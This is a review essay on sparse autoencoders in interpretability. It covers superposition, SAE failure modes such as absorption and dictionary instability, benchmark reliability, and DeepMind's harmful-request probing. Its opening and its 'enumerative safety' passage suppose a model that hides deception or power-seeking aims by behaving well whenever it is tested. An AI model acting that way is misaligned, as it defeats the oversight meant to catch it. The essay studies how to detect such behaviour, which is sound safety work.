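# When the failure of sparse autoencoders counts against interpretability as a whole

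## What sparse autoencoders are and what they were meant to achieve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, hoping to split those states into parts that a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causal mechanisms inside a network. This is a branch of interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal states and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

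The plainest reason to look inside a model is to check for deception. A model inclined to deceive its developers would presumably behave well under test, so good behaviour there is weak evidence that the inclination is absent. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, likens relying on such evidence to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. One may learn something from how they answer, but not enough. He hopes eventually to have a "brain scan", a check-up that would very probably catch a tendency to lie or to seek power, along with other faults. For some years, much of the field thought SAEs were the way to build one.

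### From neurons to directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an *activation* for each token, which is a vector, or list, of typically thousands of numbers. Later layers work from the activations of earlier ones, so those activations must contain, in some form, any information about the text that the later layers use.

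Each number in a language model's activation is called a "neuron", and most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Interpreting an activation one neuron at a time therefore mostly doesn't work, though it would be the simplest approach. It sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons for curves and for wheels.

So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the activation, and to read an activation along it one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The classic evidence that directions carry meaning comes from word vectors, where, as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, the step from "women" to "men" is roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from such cases. It holds that an activation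 x is roughly a weighted sum

x ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction for one property of the text, such as being in French, and each s is the strength of that property in the text at hand. A property that the network itself represents and uses is a *feature*, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and committed themselves to none.

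The hypothesis requires only the last step, from strengths to activation, to be linear; the strengths can depend on the text in any way, however complicated. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this linearity, which is that most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a later layer needs only a weighted sum to read a direction. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. For SAEs, a more important difference is between the claim that *some* features are directions, which has good support, and the much bolder claim that all of them are. Candidate counterexamples to the bolder claim include the days of the week, which some models appear to place around a circle.

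### Superposition

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others, but this need not make the features unreadable, as a small example shows.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three concepts, A, B and C, as directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The overlap between any two directions is −0.5. Suppose also that we measure the layer's activation along each direction and pass the result through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

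| Active concepts | Activation | Readings on A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When three concepts are stored in two dimensions and only one is active, it can be recovered perfectly. When two are active, the right two are recovered, but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the result is identical to an empty activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no decoder of any kind could then tell whether all three concepts were active or none were.

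Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often concepts are active together. If each of three concepts is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or 1% of the inputs on which any of them is active. Most concepts are *sparse*, meaning that they are active on few inputs (few sentences are about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example).

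Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements, at least in tiny networks. They trained networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, when the features were sparse. Networks without the ReLU never represented all five. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results generalise to real models, and they suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to their toy model.

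In a large model the room for overlap is much greater than in a plane. Suppose that a layer represents d features, of which at most k are active at once. Shi and colleagues, in their survey of the theory, give the width that suffices for recovery as something of the order of k log(d/k), provided that the directions are suitably spread and the decoder searches for the sparsest combination that fits. For 20 active features out of a million that expression comes to about 216. Even with a generous constant in front, a few thousand dimensions could hold a million features. (A single linear readout for all of them does worse and needs a width that grows roughly with k².)

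All of these calculations require knowing the directions, which nobody does for a trained language model. Standard statistical tools such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. If models use superposition, finding their directions requires a method that can learn more directions than there are dimensions, using only the activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

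An SAE is such a method. It takes in an activation x and does two things with it:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation of n numbers into a much longer list f(x) of M numbers, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of D, each weighted by its entry in f(x), plus a constant c. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and together the columns form the *dictionary*. A *latent* is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation level.

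Training adjusts W, b, D and c on a very large number of activations so as to minimise

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

The left-hand term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sum of the entries of f(x) multiplied by a constant λ, so each active latent adds to the loss. Ideally, this term would penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the sum is used instead.

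In the example of the plane, the ideal SAE has the directions of A, B and C as both the rows of W and the columns of D, with b and c set to zero. When an activation contains only A, the SAE reproduces it exactly, using one latent. When an activation contains both A and B, the correct two latents activate, but the output is the original activation scaled by half.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active a latent should be. Suppose A is active at strength 1 and the SAE uses the right latent at level a. The loss is then (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.2 the SAE's estimate is 0.9 instead of 1. This is called *shrinkage*. To reduce it, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated deciding which latents are active from estimating how active they are,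 and applied the penalty only to the decision. Other variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries (TopK), or learn a separate threshold for each latent (JumpReLU).

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, or to what the model does with a direction. It rewards close copies made from few pieces. That the pieces will turn out to be the model's features is a further hypothesis, and for this reason Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent" for what the SAE learns. Many writers say "feature" for both, which can mislead. Amodei, for instance, reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary in question had 34 million latents, of which, by Shi and colleagues' account, only about 12 million were live, meaning that they ever became active. And even live latents may overlap. The makers of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400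 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, cautioned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. (Their collection took over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, which gives some idea of the investment.)

### Scores and labels

Since no one has the true list of features to compare with, researchers judge SAEs by substitutes.

*Explained variance* puts the reconstruction error on a common scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean, so a perfect copy scores 1 and always guessing the mean scores 0. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. Raising λ lowers L0 but makes the copy less accurate, so fair comparisons use whole curves of explained variance against L0. *Loss recovered* measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the copy replaces the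 original activation.

Researchers report loss recovered alongside explained variance because explained variance can make an SAE look better than it is. Squared error gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that matter to the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. An SAE whose training also took account of the model's output used two, and disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the output.

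The reconstruction error also complicates experiments that use an SAE to intervene on a model. If a researcher edits a latent and feeds the edited reconstruction back into the model, the model's response reflects both the edit and the error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends adding only the difference that the edit makes, D(f′ − f), to the original activation, where f and f′ are the lists of latent values before and after the edit. This preserves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct but leaves it unexplained.

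A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand, so another language model reads the passages on which each latent is most active and writes a short description of what the latent means. The description is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by scoring how well it predicts the latent's activity on passages the labelling model has not seen. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team noted that averaging these scores over randomly drawn latents can hide a problem. A few latents with no clear meaning are active on a great many tokens, so they barely change the average but take part in a large share of all reconstructions.

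Progress on one of these measures may not bring progress on another. The gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a copy of similar quality. But when raters blindly judged latents from both kinds of SAE (150 from one language model and 192 from another), the difference in interpretability was small and statistically inconclusive (p = 0.06). The raters were the authors and their colleagues, who had experience with the task.

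### Neighbouring tools

Several other tools are often discussed alongside SAEs. A *transcoder* has the same sparse design but learns to reproduce a model component's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for several layers at once, so a feature that persists across layers doesn't have to be learned separately for each. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, such as those from honest and dishonest statements, to detect a property they chose in advance. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behavior.

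Researchers can also use SAE latents to steer a model. When Anthropic increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in one of its models, the model mentioned the bridge whatever the topic of conversation.

### Three hopes

In an exchange on X, a co-author of the DeepMind post recalled the early hopes for SAEs as "very ambitious": to find unknown unknowns, to represent them crisply, and ideally to decompose the model's activations completely. (Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, copied the exchange beneath the post.) An SAE could fulfil one of these hopes without fulfilling the others.

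The hope for a complete list matters most for checking alignment. Marks connects it with a plan called "enumerative safety", which is to list everything a model represents and then search the list for anything dangerous. A complete list is attractive because a safety check would ideally show that a model lacks something, such as a certain kind of hidden aim, and a search can support that conclusion only to the extent that it is exhaustive. A linear probe can't show this, because someone first has to think of the danger and collect examples of it. Behavioural tests can't show it either if the model behaves well whenever it is tested.

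A partial list is much less useful for this purpose than its length suggests. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million would be at most 3% of them, and the absence of "plan to deceive the developers" from the list would be almost no evidence that the model lacks that concept. We also have no reason to think that the missing concepts are a random sample. Training favors latents that lower the average error over the training text, and a latent that is active once in a hundred million tokens barely lowers it. A dangerous disposition might well be active that rarely.

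Even a complete list of a model's concepts would not be enough by itself. Any model trained on spy novels has a concept of deception, and developers need to know whether the model uses that concept when dealing with them. The plan therefore requires a complete list, correct labels, and an account of how the model uses the listed concepts. That is a lot to expect from a method trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely.

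A more modest goal is a crisp representation, in which a concept that people already have in mind corresponds to one latent, or a handful, active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. Marks gives an example from his own work of how this could help. A classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies had come to rely on gender. The researchers inspected the latents it used and removed those related to gender, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting the gendered words was later found to work well on the same task, and Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought. He still thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in the general problem of overseeing a model's cognition when no data isolates the part one worries about. Another participant in the exchange doubted that this problem would arise often, since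 anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could put it into making the data.

Finally, discovery requires only that some of the latents point to something real that nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind while assembling harmful and harmless requests to train a detector. The SAE latents led them to notice formatting differences between the two sets, such as whether a text ended in a bracket, which a detector could have relied on instead of the harm itself. They add that they could plausibly have found these differences without SAEs, given more time. Discovery doesn't require a complete list, and many of the latents can be bad, because people check the leads afterwards. But it can never certify that a model is safe, because it may miss something.

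The more ambitious hopes for SAEs assumed that latents could "capture some canonical set of true concepts inside the model", as Smith and colleagues put it. Their team was setting fundamental SAE research aside for the time being, and they say it is unclear to them whether such concepts exist. If they don't, completeness and crispness were doubtful goals from the start. SAEs could still be useful for discovery, as other clustering techniques are even though no one claims that their clusters are the true ones.

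### Instance, method, family, programme

When an SAE falls short, the fault can lie at quite different levels, and much of the argument about SAEs depends on which level a given result counts against.

A *trained instance* is one SAE, fitted to one layer of one model using a given body of text and a given λ. It can fail for reasons that may not apply to other SAEs. For example, Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs lacked chat-specific concepts because the training text contained no conversations with the model, so they trained further versions on chat data before drawing conclusions.

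The *method* is the basic design and training procedure that all SAEs share, along with its variants. Shrinkage was a fault of the original version, and changing the encoder and the loss largely removed it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) groups SAEs with transcoders and crosscoders in a wider *family*, *sparse dictionary learning*. All of these methods assume that features are single directions that add up, that only a few are active at a time, and that looking for sparse combinations will pick out the right ones. A failure of those assumptions would affect the whole family. For example, if a model does represent the days of the week as a circle, any dictionary of single directions has to split that circle into pieces, whatever the value of λ. Whether the days of the week are such a case is still open, since Shi and colleagues note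 that a circle can also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into one layer.

The *programme* is a lasting research effort that keeps its aim and core assumptions while its methods change. The aim here is to look inside an AI system to check whether it is aligned. Linear probes serve that aim but don't belong to the family, and neither does parameter decomposition, which serves the same aim by splitting up a network's weights rather than its activations. Researchers disagree about how much understanding the aim requires. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind now aims for less understanding than it once did.

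These levels are not as neatly nested as they appear in the list. Probes and steering vectors also depend on concepts being directions, at least roughly, so evidence against linearity would count against them as well as sparse dictionary learning, while evidence against sparsity would mostly count against sparse dictionary learning alone.

An experiment with SAEs directly tests trained instances, but the most pessimistic conclusion people draw from such experiments concerns the programme. Each step from the instances to the method, then to the family, and finally to the programme requires an argument that the fault extends to the next level. The question is how many of these steps the existing results can support, and what kind of result would support all of them.

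## Whether sparse autoencoders find features the model really uses

Without a true list of a model's features, researchers have two main ways to check whether an SAE has found them. They can test the SAE on artificial data built from features they chose, or see whether a trained SAE scores better than one that had little chance to learn anything.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did both. For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them on average, each at a random strength. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which picks the largest entries across a whole batch of activations instead of within each one) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries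 inside larger ones). Every SAE had 3,200 latents and aimed for 20 active at a time, so its size and sparsity matched the data, whereas nobody knows the right values for a language model.

In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features. The other three recovered 7–9%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

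An SAE with a poor dictionary can still reconstruct its input fairly well, partly because some features are active far more often than others. With this spread of frequencies, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could leave out the rarest 1,600 features and reconstruct its input almost as well. This defect follows from the training objective, which averages the error over all samples. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that sampling the training text differently, or giving more weight to inputs with large errors, improves access to rare concepts. But choosing which text to sample requires some idea of which concepts to look for.

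Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other designs had reconstructed the activations in a different way. TopK's result is only limited evidence that the problem can be fixed, because TopK showed no such advantage on a real language model, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the simplicity of the artificial data.

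They also argue that real features would be harder to recover than their independent ones, because real features are correlated. But their data were probably harder than real activations in another respect. The rough estimate of sufficient width given earlier, k log(d/k), is about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, and their space had exactly 100. For the SAEs they trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents out of 73,728, the estimate is about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. If the number of latents roughly indicates the number of features, the real activations were much less crowded.

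The mismatch also occurs without crowding. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, the three weaker designs explained 77–89% of the variance, but the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.5 or less. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same benchmark with the settings its makers recommend and got 0.56 to 0.79 on a related measure. The two measures match features to latents differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but some of the failure may come from training settings rather than the designs.

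### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare trained SAEs with three versions that could learn much less. In the *frozen decoder* version, the latents had fixed random directions and only the rest of the SAE could learn. In the *frozen encoder* version, random weights and a learned threshold determined which inputs each latent responded to. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They had noticed that an ordinary SAE's explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86.

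The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier detects a concept, such as sentiment, from the single most relevant latent or the five most relevant. Chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone.

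| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also did nearly as well on automatic labels. A language model given a latent's description could tell which passages activated it 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the trained SAE.

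Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing, but no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

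The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough for training to give it a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the soft-frozen SAE may have learned a lot. When the directions were completely fixed, the causal editing score fell to 0.55, and even then the encoder was free to learn. The baselines still show that an SAE can score well with much of it left random, so a good score is weak evidence that its directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs as a paradigm.

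Some of the close scores probably reflect a poor test. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves all the other facts alone, so the trained SAE's score suggests that it hardly edited anything on that layer either.

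A high editing score wouldn't show that the model normally uses the edited latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, found by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, in which an edit suggested a wrong explanation because it changed the model's answer through a route that had been dormant until the edit activated it. The opposite error is also possible, since a model with a backup route can keep its answer after losing a feature it was using.

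### SAEs on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the original and the random models, had another language model label 100 latents from each SAE, and tested the labels.

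In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so a word never had the same vector twice. Scores then fell to about chance, so not everything passes the test.

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. If the word "dog" always enters as the same vector, it will leave a recognisable trace after several layers of random arithmetic, and an SAE can find a latent that is active on "dog". The label "dog" would be correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input already has the sparse, overlapping structure that SAEs look for, and that random networks preserve it or even strengthen it. (That activations reflect the data as well as the model is one argument for decomposing weights instead.)

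A good label score is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects anything the model learned. Latents from trained models could still be less shallow than those from random models, and Heap and colleagues found a sign that they are. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues call this measure preliminary, and they explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture only what a random model contains. The defect they identified is in the metric, and routine comparison with random models would largely fix it.

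### When recovery is possible at all

Part of the problem has a mathematical explanation. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified SAE and proved that, for certain arrangements of features, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error. But even an SAE with the right directions does not recover the features correctly unless they are extremely sparse.

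In the earlier example of the plane, A, B and C lie at 120 degrees to one another. If they are active at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, each reading is the feature's own strength minus half the sum of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After the ReLU, only A remains, at less than half its true strength. Cui and colleagues show that recovery becomes exact in the limit where almost no input has more than one active feature, because features then don't interfere with one another.

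A better method would only partly avoid this. The three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so the same activation is also 0.4 of A plus 0.2 of B, with no C. A slower search for the sparsest combination would return this answer and so find B, which the SAE missed because of its one-step encoder. The search would still miss C, as would any other method that saw only this activation, because the two mixtures produce the same activation.

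It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The simplified SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no constants or sparsity penalty, and the features are independent. The overlaps in the plane are also very large, at 0.5. In thousands of dimensions, each additional feature does far less harm, though the harm adds up when a hundred or more are active at once. As a fix, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to the dimensions where features interfere most, and they report that this makes latents easier to interpret.

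### Absorption

A different problem arises even when features don't overlap. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined a latent in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" was active there, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Removing this second latent's contribution made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but removing everything except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The latent for "short" had absorbed the general feature, and the model was using the absorbed part.

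The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the token "short" contains both at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct the token, with a total activation of 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the token alone, with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the one with absorption has a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions. An SAE recovered all four when they were active independently, but absorption appeared when one was active only alongside another.

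Researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and varying the size and sparsity didn't eliminate it. Training for sparsity causes absorption wherever features form a hierarchy, so transcoders and crosscoders, which also reward sparsity, should be vulnerable too. This is a problem for safety work because a latent for deception could look reliable on ordinary examples but fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own latent.

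Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, change the objective so that each smaller dictionary inside the SAE has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If "starts with S" is in a small dictionary and "short" is only in the full one, the small dictionary has to reconstruct the token "short" without its special latent, and silencing "starts with S" would make that reconstruction worse. This removes much of the incentive for absorption, but it doesn't guarantee better recovery in general. Korznikov and colleagues tried four designs on SynthSAEBench, which does contain hierarchies of features, and Matryoshka had the lowest similarity to the true features.

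### Dictionaries that disagree

If there is one right dictionary and training finds it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of features were shared between such runs. If one run yielded a latent for an intention to deceive and another run on the same model and data didn't, an auditor who saw only the second dictionary would be reassured merely because of its random starting weights.

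Runs may disagree for a fairly harmless reason: if the model has many more features than the dictionary has latents, each run may find a different sample of real features, and combining several runs would give a fuller list. But this can't explain the result on artificial data with equally common features, where there was a latent for every feature and BatchTopK still missed nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, in the older mathematics of dictionary learning, weak conditions on the data don't guarantee a unique solution. Extra constraints could make runs agree more often, so the instability looks at least partly fixable. Even then, the latents could be wrong, because a bias such as absorption can produce the same mistake every time.

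SAEs of different sizes also differ in how finely they divide features, and a larger dictionary often splits a latent from a smaller one into several. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This leaves open whether the true feature is "starts with L" or whether there are two true features. Chanin and colleagues think either version may be more useful, depending on the context. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues made the general claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

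I don't expect better training to settle such cases, since there may be no fact to find. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a latent as having a single meaning only relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and someone has to choose that level. Any decomposition meant to give a unique list of a model's concepts would face this difficulty, whether or not it used an SAE. A linear probe avoids it only because the researcher chooses the concept beforehand.

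### What the dictionary leaves out

Even with large dictionaries, the trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues left about 15% of the variance unexplained for Gemma 2 2B (73,728 latents) and about 20% for Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents). A larger dictionary can reduce this error, but each new latent will reduce it by less if the features still missing are increasingly rare. The remaining error could also contain structure that single directions fit badly, or plain noise, and we can't tell which from its size alone. Any inexact decomposition would have this problem, though the amount of error depends on the method.

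Letting more latents be active at once also reduces the error, but it can make the latents less dependable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 and checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. As they raised the number of latents a token could use from 32 to 128, the copies became more accurate, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active fell from about 65% to 50%. The width of the dictionary made little difference.

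Rare latents often score just above TopK's cutoff, so a slight change of wording can push them below it. Some may track the wording itself and should drop out when it changes. But when Huang and colleagues added a training term that kept the rankings stable, the survival rate rose by about 9 percentage points with little change in reconstruction, so training can prevent some of the loss.

### Whether anyone could tell that a repair had worked

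Researchers mostly judge new SAE designs with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin audited six of its measures by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking them through training, and comparing them with the truth on artificial data. The two that did badly both delete the latents most associated with a concept and check that this affects a classifier in the intended way. At some settings their scores fell during training, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. On one of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary.

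The other tests were unreliable at detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions by more than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version did best in each round of training. Much of the evidence for small improvements in SAE design is therefore weaker than it looked.

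This cuts against some of the bad news as well. On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, Chanin estimated that two single-latent probing scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap between the trained SAE and the best random baseline was 0.03, so their similarity may only show that the test is blunt. With five latents, the threshold falls to about 0.012 and the trained SAE is ahead by 0.05. (Chanin's thresholds cover repeated tests of one SAE, and scores vary further between training runs.)

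Smith and colleagues worry that average scores hide a few very active latents, and Zhang and Wang measured how much such latents contribute. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, make up about 8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The latents that contribute most tend to duplicate one another and to be harder to interpret, so Zhang and Wang propose weighting latents by how much they contribute.

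The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but it was also poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. It builds on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who had asked the more practical question of whether SAEs beat ordinary classifiers.

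## How sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods on practical tasks

An SAE with a flawed dictionary might still be useful, so several research groups have compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks, such as flagging harmful requests. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make possible something that wasn't before.

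### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful user requests from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A harmful request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on this task. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation, so it can pick up any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A *sparse probe* uses only a few SAE latents. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each of them, a sparse probe should find those latents and be less able to fit accidental patterns. It should then do better than the ordinary probe out of distribution (OOD), meaning on data from a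 different source, even if the ordinary probe might do better on data like its training data.

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful requests and put harmful text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. The out-of-distribution (OOD) data came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless instructions. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

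The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single SAE latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training examples and did well on new data from the same source, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

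Part of the gap comes from information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on test data from the same source, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data (0.039 after the chat training). Some of the information that lets a probe generalise therefore seems to be missing from the reconstruction, and choosing different latents cannot recover it.

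The experiment had little chance of showing an advantage for SAEs, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. The result shows that SAEs were unnecessary for this task and that the prediction about generalisation was wrong, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where ordinary probes perform poorly.

The SAEs also helped the linear probe somewhat, because their latents had led the team to accidental differences between the two sets of requests. One was the closing brackets mentioned earlier. Another was that only the harmless set contained questions, which the team noticed through a latent that seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed such differences before the comparison, and the linear probe would presumably have generalised less well if they hadn't.

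### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to make them change direction. But other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at other kinds of probing, at steering, and at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The few successes against proper baselines came mostly from niche or contrived settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing tasks where they beat other methods.

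The team therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other projects, including comparisons between related models and studies of models trained to deceive. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. They also thought transcoders and crosscoders were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon".

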